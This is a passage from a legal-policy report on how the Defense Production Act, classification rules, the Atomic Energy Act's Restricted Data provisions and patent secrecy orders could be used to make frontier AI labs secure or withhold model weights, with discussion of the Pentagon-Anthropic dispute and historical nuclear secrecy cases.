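| Accepting would violate another order or regulation under the Act or related laws | Useful only if two government demands conflict |

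The lab must also reject a delivery date it cannot meet and offer the earliest date it can. For example, a lab ordered to reach RAND's top security level in 60 days would have to reject that date.

These protections apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the government can override them for a particular order. The lab would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize the order.

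### Allocation

Section 101(a) also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. During the Korean War the government used this power to divide aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. According to Rozenshtein, the Trump and Biden administrations used it during the pandemic to redirect vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies to domestic use.

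The allocation power is worded extremely broadly, but the government has little experience using it. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a Syracuse law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that officials have barely used it since the Korean War.

Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation order called a directive can require a company to do something or stop doing it. For example, it can prohibit a company from using a facility for a particular purpose. However, Commerce's stated policy is to use allocation only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defense, or when relying on priority orders would severely disrupt the wider economy.

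Under section 4511(b), the president may not use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs for it cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling general civilian distribution, and routine rated orders do not need them.

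A rule about scarcity fits model weights poorly, because a lab can copy them at almost no cost. Giving the Pentagon a copy leaves every other customer's supply unchanged. The computing power that runs the model is scarce, so allocating it would be much closer to what Congress intended in 1950.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute about how the military could use its Claude models, not about theft. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

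Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he might invoke the DPA if Amodei did not accept. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, noted that Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order.

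As a result, no judge had to decide what the Act allows. But the episode started a useful debate among lawyers over whether a model without Anthropic's restrictions was the same product on different terms or a product Anthropic did not sell.

### Does the Act cover things a company does not sell?

During the pandemic, the government came close to testing in court whether the DPA can make a company accept orders for a product it does not ordinarily make. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. But GM had already started working with a ventilator company. In April it received a rated contract worth $489 million, and it did not challenge the government's authority in court.

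FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the broad view that companies can be forced to accept orders for things they do not ordinarily supply. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, disagrees, arguing that if Congress wanted this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Commerce's regulation partly supports him because it lets a company, by default, reject an order for a service it does not perform.

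Rozenshtein sees arguments for both sides. The Act explicitly gives the president power to direct the economy, so Congress clearly meant to allow some compulsion. But courts are suspicious when the executive branch claims vast authority based on ambiguous wording, and an order is harder to defend the less it resembles a demand for priority access to an existing product.

He applied this to two possible demands. One was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The Pentagon could argue that the weights and capabilities were unchanged and only the terms differed. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought neither side had "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government.

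If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, the result would look much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubted that this would be enough and compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those requests. But the FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts carry out powers they already have, so the DPA would give the government a stronger starting point.

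Ball and Frazier instead doubt that the DPA could support compulsory testing of a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort or industrial need. Their objection would be much weaker against a security order for a model the military already uses, but it would matter for a lab that sells only to the public.

A hardening order falls somewhere between the two demands on Anthropic. The lab would not have to change the model's weights or its answers, which helps the government argue that it is buying an existing product. But the order would mostly require changes to the lab itself, which might have to build enclaves, replace its network and change how hundreds of people work.

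### A rated order for the illustrative lab

Suppose the Pentagon sent the illustrative lab a DO-rated order with these terms:

- The lab will provide a year of access to its best model for 5,000 Pentagon users, starting in 90 days.
- Within nine months, it will run this service from facilities that meet SL4, RAND's second-highest security level.
- By the same date, it will hold every other copy of the model's weights at SL4, including copies that serve only commercial customers.
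- Everyone who can read the weights will undergo a federal background check.
- Government inspectors may visit all four data centers, and the lab will report any attempted theft within a day.

The first term is easy to defend if the lab already sells access to businesses. The lab would be providing a familiar service, and the basic purpose of a rated order is to put the Pentagon ahead of other customers.

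The second is less certain. A lab that sells only an ordinary internet service could say it does not offer secure hosting, but one that already runs models for the military on isolated networks would have trouble saying so. The labs that have cooperated most with the government may therefore be the easiest to compel, at least for the kinds of service they have already sold.

The second term also has a loophole, because the lab could build one SL4 enclave at a data center it owns and serve the Pentagon from there without improving security for the copies at the other three sites.

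Only the third term would prevent this, and it is the hardest to defend. The Pentagon would argue that it cannot buy a secure service if the supplier leaves an identical copy somewhere insecure. That concern is reasonable, since the military would not accept a secret radar from a company that left the blueprints in an unlocked office, and ordinary defense contracts contain many rules about a supplier's facilities.

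The lab's best reply is that the Act lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority." Securing a commercial copy does not move the Pentagon ahead of anyone, since commercial customers would get the same service at the same speed. In the lab's view, the third term would regulate its private business through a condition attached to a purchase.

A court could accept either argument, but the lab's seems stronger, especially if the Pentagon's purchase was small. An order for a few million dollars of access that required several hundred million dollars of construction would look like a pretext. The government could strengthen its case by buying a lot of the service, paying for the extra security, and documenting why theft of the commercial copy would harm a particular military program.

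Even a successful order would cover only the model it named. If the lab had a better model in internal use or still in training, the lab could say it made that one only for its own use. The Pentagon could ask for access to every new model as soon as it worked, but such an order would cover models further removed from anything the lab sells.

Instead of a purchase, Commerce could try an allocation directive, which might prohibit the lab from running its best model in any data center that did not meet SL4. This would apply directly to commercial copies, and the words "upon such conditions" give it better textual support than the third term of the rated order has. But "allocate" normally means to divide up or assign, and the directive would regulate security without assigning anything to anyone.

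The directive could also restrict the civilian market. Suppose the lab's four data centers carry equal shares of its traffic, and the two rented ones cannot meet SL4. The directive would then remove half of the lab's capacity. The lab would argue that the president had to make the findings in section 4511(b). The government might reply that those findings concern a "material" and that access to a model is a service. Even if the government won that point, it could still lose on the meaning of "allocate."

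### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order, or a demand for information under section 705, faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine would not deter a frontier lab, but the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignored it would risk much larger penalties for contempt.

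According to Rozenshtein, Bullock expects a lab to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. That makes sense when compliance means removing a clause from a contract. But hardening a lab's security takes months, so the lab could plan and buy equipment while the court considered its case.

Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later rules the order invalid. If the illustrative lab had to suspend service to commercial customers while it moved its weights, and those customers sued, it could use section 707 as a defense.

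The protection may also cover informal requests. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that section 707 could excuse a manufacturer's late delivery of airliners when the delays were caused by informal government requests to give military work priority. A lab would still be safer with a written order, particularly if the request had no clear connection to a defense contract.

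However, section 707 doesn't make the government pay the company's costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide the military had ordered during the Vietnam War, wanted the government to reimburse what they had spent settling veterans' lawsuits. The Supreme Court rejected their claims, reading section 707 as giving them immunity but not reimbursement. A lab that expected the government to cover its lost sales would have to negotiate that separately.

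### Paying for security under Title III

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to support industries that matter to national defense. The loan provisions explicitly mention protecting productive capacity. The president can also have government-owned equipment installed in private industrial facilities. The government might lend a lab money to build an enclave, or commit to buying hardware that a supplier would not otherwise develop.

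Title III does not let the government force a lab to accept funding, so in practice it works much like a contract. Its advantage is that it can finance protections for the commercial weights as well as a government copy.

The main constraint is funding. Congress provided $1 billion for DPA purchases in July 2025, and the Trump administration has used it for energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline, among other projects. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for DPA programs in fiscal 2027. The Congressional Research Service highlights categories such as chemicals, minerals and munitions, but not AI security.

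Subsidies and purchases above $50 million to address a single industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress. The president can waive this requirement in a national emergency or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense, and recent presidents have done so regularly. An administration with the money could therefore probably fund an expensive enclave.

### In force until December 11, 2026

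The Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. Its main powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026. A stopgap law then moved that date to December 11, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). The stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and took effect in September.

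If Congress misses the December deadline, the effects will differ from one power to another.

| Power | After a lapse |
|---|---|
| Priority and allocation (Title I) | The government cannot issue new rated contracts, but existing ones continue |
| Loans, purchases and subsidies (Title III) | New deals stop, and existing obligations continue |
| Information gathering (section 705) | Uncertain: the section's own wording adds two years, but the expiry clause does not exempt it |
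| Protection from lawsuits (section 707) | Continues |
| Voluntary agreements (section 708) | Continues |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the last two among the provisions that never expire. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says that agencies could arguably keep placing rated orders under a broad rated contract signed before the lapse. An official who expects to need a lab's services might therefore want to sign such a contract before December 11.

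Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, so it is likely to do so again eventually, possibly with changes. In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the expiring powers to September 2031 and allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of August, the Senate had no companion bill. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have attached the changes to the annual defense bill. Its text limits control of general civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

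The emergency requirement might not stop a security order, since presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies and could declare another over the theft of AI models. But the requirement would at least force the president to make a public case. The committee's bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still a small sum for a frontier lab.

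### Objections from both parties

Republicans criticized Biden's reporting requirement as overreach. Rozenshtein points out that a Republican administration then threatened Anthropic with Title I, which is far more coercive. Some members of Congress had also objected when Biden used the Act to support clean energy.

Democrats responded to the Anthropic dispute with an amendment by Representative Sam Liccardo of California that would have barred federal agencies from retaliating against AI and emerging technology vendors, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that the amendment failed in committee, with support split along party lines. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, called it "out of place" in a law that usually has bipartisan support,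 and said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes the more general complaint that administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. The coal and pipeline projects make this complaint harder to dismiss. An official who wanted to use the Act against a credible threat of theft would have to persuade people who had already heard many weaker national security claims.

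The unanimous committee vote suggests that both parties want to keep the Act but are willing to narrow Title I, the part most needed for a hardening order.

### Which of the five demands it reaches

The Defense Production Act most clearly authorizes the government to require reports from AI labs. The government can probably also use it to make a lab strengthen security for a service the lab already sells to the government, but requiring the same for copies used only commercially would be very risky legally.

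A rated order could support vetting for staff who work on the government's service. It could also require that only citizens have access, which would give the lab the same defense against discrimination claims as an ordinary contract clause. But if the order applied that rule to every copy of the weights, the illustrative lab would have to remove 360 of its 900 people from work on them and might then be unable to perform the order. The Act does not let the government stop researchers from resigning to avoid a background check.

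Section 705 could help officials find out who has access, but the House bill would make this harder by barring the president from using the section's information power to obtain sensitive personal information.

Title I is poorly suited to making a lab withhold a model. A rated order can make the lab supply the government first, and a large enough order might leave little computing power for anyone else. But publishing the model's weights takes hardly any computing power, so the lab could fill the order and still post them online. The government could try to forbid publication with an allocation directive, but this would raise all the doubts about allocation and add a free speech dispute.

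The Act gives the government very little power to supervise a lab. Section 705 allows inspections, but inspectors cannot veto the lab's later decisions. The Act's old requisition title might have supported a takeover. Because Congress let that title expire, a court would probably hesitate to read the same power into the word "allocate." A separate law, the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders, but those orders must be for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, which excludes commercial model weights.

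The government could also seek influence as an investor. In July 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, putting the Pentagon on course to become the company's largest shareholder. A similar deal with a lab might include a government observer or a say over security policy. But the lab would have to agree to sell the shares, and $400 million would buy a very small stake at frontier labs' valuations.

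## Classifying what a private lab has made

The Defense Production Act is a poor tool for stopping a lab from publishing its weights, and classification looks like the obvious alternative. If an official could classify a commercial model as Top Secret, nobody could lawfully post it online, and only people with clearances could work on it.

The United States has two systems for classifying information. The ordinary system, which rests on an executive order, usually doesn't cover a lab's commercial weights because the government has no stake in them, which is also why a facility clearance usually doesn't cover them. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen worked it out at home, but it could cover a commercial model only because of what the model contains about nuclear technology.

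### What officials can classify

The ordinary rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) supervises classification across the government. Its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) describes the order as defining the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

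An official can classify something for the first time only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has classification authority, either directly from the president or through a written delegation.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
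- The official can identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The weights of a frontier model would easily meet most of these conditions, but not the requirement that the government have a stake in the information. The order also includes this requirement in its definition of "information," so a lab's commercial weights do not count as information for the order's purposes.

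An official who used the order's rule on compilations to try to get around this would still have to meet the order's other standards, including the one about ownership and control. The rule allows the government to classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new and sensitive, and a model trained on public text is arguably such a collection.

According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless the product drew on classified information the developer had received or the government acquired a proprietary interest in the product. Obama's order has no such sentence, but its definition of information leads to nearly the same result.

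The order does not define "control," which leaves some room for argument. A government lawyer could say that the government controls any weights that a company needs a license to export. A court would probably require more than a power to regulate, because the government regulates so many things that this reading would make the ownership requirement almost meaningless.

### Four ways the weights might qualify

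A contract is the simplest route. An agency can classify a model that a lab trains for it, as the discussion of facility clearances explained. The order also requires a lab working for an agency to protect anything it produces that it believes needs classification, and to send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. This duty does not cover what the lab makes for other customers.

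A model could also become classified through training on classified data, as in the earlier example of a model that learns from intelligence reports. The order treats restating classified information, or generating it in a new form, as "derivative classification," and the new material carries the old markings. However, engineers can often store the changes from such training in a small separate file and leave the original weights untouched. The agency could then classify that file, and any model combined with it, while the lab kept selling the original.

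The government could also buy all the rights to the model, which would make it the owner of the weights and let it classify every copy. An ordinary license would not be enough, because the lab would still own the model and control every copy except the government's. An outright purchase is legally the most straightforward way to classify an existing model, but the lab has to be willing to sell, and it would still own its next model.

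Finally, an agency might test a private model and classify the results. The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes such a test. Citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA declined to comment.

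A list of weaknesses in classified networks is the sort of information the order was written to cover. The government can classify the list and the test reports, and cleared lab employees who receive them have to keep them secret. But the test does not give the government any stake in the weights, which the lab had already made. Someone who stole the weights might be able to find the same weaknesses again, so a secret test result can be a good reason to protect a model, but it does not give officials the legal power to do so.

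The government can also keep its own AI procedures secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin 2026) reported in August that the White House would not disclose what was in its voluntary framework for evaluating models, or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Secrecy makes such arrangements harder for the public or Congress to examine, but it does not make a voluntary request legally binding.

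### Could a president widen the order?

A president could remove the ownership requirement by issuing a new executive order. Obama's order replaced earlier ones by Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush without a vote in Congress. A new order might let officials classify the weights of any model above a certain size, whoever made it. Every agency that held a copy of such a model would then have to protect it as classified.

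Classification would have little effect on a lab with no government business. The order's sanctions apply to federal employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They include reprimands, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access to classified information. Most of these would not affect a company that never had access to classified information, and a president cannot create a new crime by executive order.

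Prosecutors would have to rely on a statute, most likely the Espionage Act of 1917. It protects information "relating to the national defense," which does not have to be classified. An engineer who gave a frontier model's weights to a foreign government to help it might well be guilty of espionage even if no official had classified them. One section of the Act also punishes people who lawfully hold defense information and let someone steal it through gross negligence. In theory, prosecutors could use this section against executives who ignored repeated warnings about their security.

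But applying the section to a company's own commercial product would be a big step, and courts have not treated everything useful to an enemy as protected. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany detailed reports on American aircraft production. He had compiled them from magazines, catalogs, letters to manufacturers and conversations, all lawfully accessible to anyone willing to do the work. The government would have a better case with unpublished model weights, which are not accessible in this way, but it would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's weights relate to the national defense.

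### Restricted Data

Congress took a much stricter approach to nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, created a category called Restricted Data. It now covers all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

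The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules, points out that they are unusual because the data becomes secret without any official having to act, and the government does not have to own it. People therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified," although neither phrase appears in the Act.

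The Energy Department, which now administers these rules, is more cautious about classifying private work than the Act's wording might suggest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and the decision must be in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register but need not give any details.

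When the department assesses new information, it considers whether experts already know it so widely that classifying it would look foolish, and whether publication would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon or would benefit the public. Officials cannot classify the information if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Quist doubts that the Act allows this much discretion, because Congress made the data secret from the start and gave officials only the power to release it.

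The penalties apply to anyone, not just people who have signed a secrecy agreement. A person who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only had reason to believe this would happen, the maximum is ten years. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction before any disclosure happens.

Energy Department officials told the House Committee on Government Operations that possessing Restricted Data is not a crime in itself, and the committee concluded that private citizens do not have to submit their work for review, even if they suspect it is Restricted Data. The Act does impose one narrow reporting duty, which requires anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to either apply for a patent or describe the invention to the department within about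 six months. If a lab's model designed a better way to enrich uranium, the lab might have to report it.

### Private work the government has controlled

The government has used or invoked this authority against private work several times.

| When | Private work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | A *Scientific American* article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe | The Atomic Energy Commission asked for cuts. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies |
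| 1960s | Research by four companies on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges | The Commission asked the companies to stop, and they did |
| From 1969 | Laser fusion research by KMS, a Michigan company | KMS consulted the Commission, which considered some of the work to be born classified |
| 2001 | SILEX, a process for separating isotopes with lasers | The Energy Secretary declared certain information about it to be Restricted Data |

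SILEX was the first case under regulations the department adopted in 1998, but it was not the only time the government had classified private information under the Act. The director of the department's classification office remembered at least one other case, which also involved separating isotopes with lasers, and a former director remembered KMS. Secrecy News, a publication on government secrecy, at first called SILEX the only case, then corrected itself. In 1972 the Commission had published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to tell it when a process had been shown to work.

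The companies in these cases mostly cooperated, so the cases provide little evidence of what would happen if a lab refused. All of them also involved technology at the center of the Act's definition. Training a language model, unlike enriching uranium, is not one of the main steps in making a bomb.

Government lawyers have not always been sure that the Act covers private work. In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had probably meant it to, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove the doubt. Congress did not add them. In the 1960s the Commission drafted a regulation on private Restricted Data, and in 1965 a Justice Department lawyer wrote that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied. Justice officials later agreed to the regulation on the condition that the Commission remove its references to criminal penalties.

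The Commission revised the draft several more times but never issued it. Instead it went back to negotiating "no-fund contracts," in which a company accepted secrecy terms but received no money. Officials found it safer to get a company's written agreement than to rely only on the law, even though it was the strongest secrecy law in the country.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine based in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb by interviewing scientists and Energy Department employees, without access to classified documents. The magazine refused to cooperate with the government, which sued to stop publication.

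The government admitted that some of the article's information was already public, but argued that nobody had ever put it together correctly. In its view, it did not matter that Morland had done the work himself. The magazine replied that the Act was so broad that it banned constitutionally protected speech, and so vague that citizens could not tell what was secret.

On March 26, 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction against publication. He found the Act neither vague nor overbroad. He did not expressly discuss the born-secret idea, though the House Committee on Government Operations thought he had arguably accepted it.

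The magazine appealed, but in September, before the appeals court ruled, another publication printed essentially the same information. The injunction no longer served any purpose, so the government dropped the case. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, and other judges do not have to follow it. A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the secret court papers. The government did not prosecute anyone, but the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

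The case would help an official who wants to stop a release, because a judge barred a magazine for almost six months from publishing an article built largely from interviews and public sources. A lab would be in a weaker position than the magazine in some ways. Morland's article was plainly speech about public policy, and a two-terabyte file of numbers is harder to describe that way. Nobody else could independently reproduce the lab's exact weights, so an injunction might also remain useful for longer. However, Warren acted because he believed the article could help another country build a hydrogen bomb, and a model that was only very good at programming would not raise the same fear.

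### Congress's doubts in 1980

The House committee investigated the case as part of a wider inquiry into government control of private ideas. Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, told the committee that the 1954 law was "illusory," because the government had gone to court and the information had still come out. He asked an Energy Department lawyer whether the department relied mainly on the threat of using the law, rather than on the law itself. The lawyer answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases."

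Government experts normally refuse to say whether an article about nuclear weapons is accurate, because their comments would help the reader. The committee also noted that by suing *The Progressive*, the government had publicly confirmed that Morland was right. The defense secretary said so in an affidavit.

The committee reserved judgment on Restricted Data because the newly released court papers had not reached it in time, so it did not formally conclude that the born-secret rule was unwise or unconstitutional. But it warned that if the Justice Department chose not to prosecute anyone, the Energy Department might be left with "a virtually unenforceable Atomic Energy Act."

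### Can a model be Restricted Data?

A frontier model might be able to explain how to build a nuclear weapon even if no one gave it classified documents. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and AI models are now well past undergraduate physics. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a Princeton University analysis, Zhang and Henderson considered whether the Atomic Energy Act would apply to such a model.

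They think that a model's answer could well be Restricted Data if it contained instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if the model had pieced them together from public sources, as Morland did. They add that if a lab publishes weights from which anyone can extract the information, the weights, or some part of them, may be born secret. If the lab keeps the weights private and reliably filters the answers, they think perhaps only the forbidden answers are born secret.

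They also argue that a lab might find it hard to claim it had no reason to expect harm. Judge Warren seems to have inferred from the danger of the information that the magazine had reason to expect harm. AI companies have publicly warned that their models could soon help people build weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings against them.

This reasoning is plausible for a lab that is about to publish its weights, but it works less well against theft. A filter can block customers' dangerous questions, but a thief who has copied the weights can run the model without it. Private weights may be as dangerous in a thief's hands as published ones, yet under this reasoning they are less likely to be Restricted Data. The government could reply that the private weights contain the same data with or without a filter. That is a reasonable reading of "all data," but no court has considered it.

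It is also hard to say which part of a model would be secret. Zhang and Henderson suggest that it might be only the weights attributable to the nuclear information. But a model's knowledge is usually spread across many weights that also do other things, so an official could not redact a few of them like paragraphs in a report.

A lab may be unable to find out whether its model contains Restricted Data. Its staff could ask the model for a bomb design, but only people with access to the real designs could confirm that the answer was correct, and under the department's rules those people are not supposed to comment on suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. The lab would need a confidential arrangement with the government to test the model. If the department then classified the weights, it would have to publish a notice in the Federal Register. Foreign spies might learn from the notice,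 even if it gave no details, that some private model was worth stealing.

The Act generally requires a background investigation before a person gets access to Restricted Data. If the Energy Secretary declared the illustrative lab's best model to be Restricted Data, few of the lab's 900 staff could keep working on it at first. Most of the citizens could be locked out for about eight months if their investigations took as long as the average one for a Top Secret clearance. The 240 foreign persons might never regain access. The Act allows exceptions where they are clearly consistent with the national interest, and the government would need to grant them generously if it wanted the lab to keep operating.

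The lab would also have an easy way to avoid the Atomic Energy Act. It could remove nuclear material from the training data, or train the model to forget it, and then argue that the new weights contained no Restricted Data. If this worked, the model would be almost as valuable to a foreign government as before, because most of what makes a frontier model worth stealing, such as its programming and research skills, is not a nuclear secret and would remain intact.

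Zhang and Henderson have doubts about the whole approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to focus on the later steps of building a weapon than on restricting information.

### A born-secret law for AI

Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a system in which designated agencies would classify dangerous AI research, even when done outside the government. They compare advances in AI algorithms to nuclear science, and argue that the government should act before a disaster because it may not be able to recover from one. They do not think agencies could do this under existing law, since courts expect Congress to clearly authorize such important policies.

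Some historical evidence supports keeping research secret. In 1940, American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

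But the halt in publication also helped the Soviet Union. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading nuclear scientists had stopped publishing in American and British journals. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a program. If American AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing on a particular method, foreign labs would notice and might work out why.

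The born-secret rule also hindered civilian research. In 1953, Oscar Ruebhausen of the New York City Bar Association told Congress that nuclear information should be "born free," except for specific categories such as weapons. An engineering professor complained in 1957 that only a favored few could learn enough about reactors to have new ideas. A similar rule for AI would affect far more people. If it covered "all data concerning" the training of advanced models, it could apply to university courses, open-source software and much of the published research on making AI safe.

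Foreign competition would also weaken the law. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification said it was pointless to withhold reactor data that other countries had already published. Labs in several countries now publish AI research, and an American law could not stop them.

A ban on publishing research would also raise a constitutional problem. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. They think the government could defend the ban only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They consider weights much easier to regulate, because the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

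A law limited to weights would avoid several of these objections. When Congress considered the original Atomic Energy Act, a Senate report warned that most nuclear secrets were secrets of nature, which other countries would eventually discover. The same is true of a clever training method, but a competitor could not discover one lab's trillion weights through research and would have to pay to train its own model. Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect more and hinder science less than keeping the research secret.

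Such a law could classify the weights of any model above a computing threshold as soon as training ended. It would also need to let labs stay in business. The Atomic Energy Commission faced the same problem with nuclear power, and in 1955 it began issuing permits that let companies use Restricted Data commercially if they followed its security rules. A lab with a similar permit could run classified weights for paying customers who saw only the model's outputs.

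Congress has also protected private information without classifying it. In 1980 it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission restrict the release of details about how private nuclear plants guard their reactors and fuel. The Commission had been unable to classify these details because they did not concern a government program. The information stayed unclassified and usually remained the company's property, but unauthorized disclosure became illegal if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or national security. This may be a better model for an AI law than Restricted Data, because it would let a regulator protect a defined set of files without making a whole science secret.

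### What classification can require

Classification is most useful for keeping a model from being released. If a lab's weights contain Restricted Data, the government can ask a court to block their release and can prosecute people who knowingly share them with an adversary. A lab also cannot publish a model it trained for the government under a classified contract. But neither form of classification clearly empowers officials to stop a lab from releasing an ordinary commercial model it built itself.

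Classification can support vetting, since people generally need a clearance to see classified information or Restricted Data. It is less useful for hardening, because the detailed rules on rooms, networks and storage mostly bind companies through contracts, permits or licenses. The Atomic Energy Act's main criminal provisions punish people who communicate, acquire or tamper with Restricted Data, so a lab that only stored it badly might not violate them.

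The government's power to require reports is even weaker. A private lab has no general duty to tell the government that its model may contain secrets, apart from the narrow rule on nuclear inventions. To supervise the lab, the government would again need its agreement, because classifying information gives officials no authority over how a private company is run.

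## Issuing secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 (35 U.S.C. §§ 181–188) lets the government forbid a private company to disclose its own invention, even if the government did not pay for the invention and owns no part of it. The Act therefore avoids the main obstacle to classifying a lab's work. Unlike Restricted Data, the invention need not relate to nuclear weapons. But the Act takes effect only after someone applies for a patent, and labs have little reason to do that for their model weights.

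A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In return, the inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it, and the government normally publishes the description. Publication is a problem if the invention is a weapon. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026) traces secrecy orders to the First World War. The government revived them in the Second, and Congress extended them into peacetime in 1951, when a peace treaty with Japan was about to release the wartime inventions from secrecy.

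### From filing to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application on arrival, including provisional ones, according to the USPTO's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure* (2023). Screeners use a list of sensitive technologies whose current version is secret. Nestor found that the 1971 version included inflatable boats and solar generators, while a 2009 version was released with almost everything except the broad headings redacted. A lab therefore cannot look up whether AI training methods are on the list.

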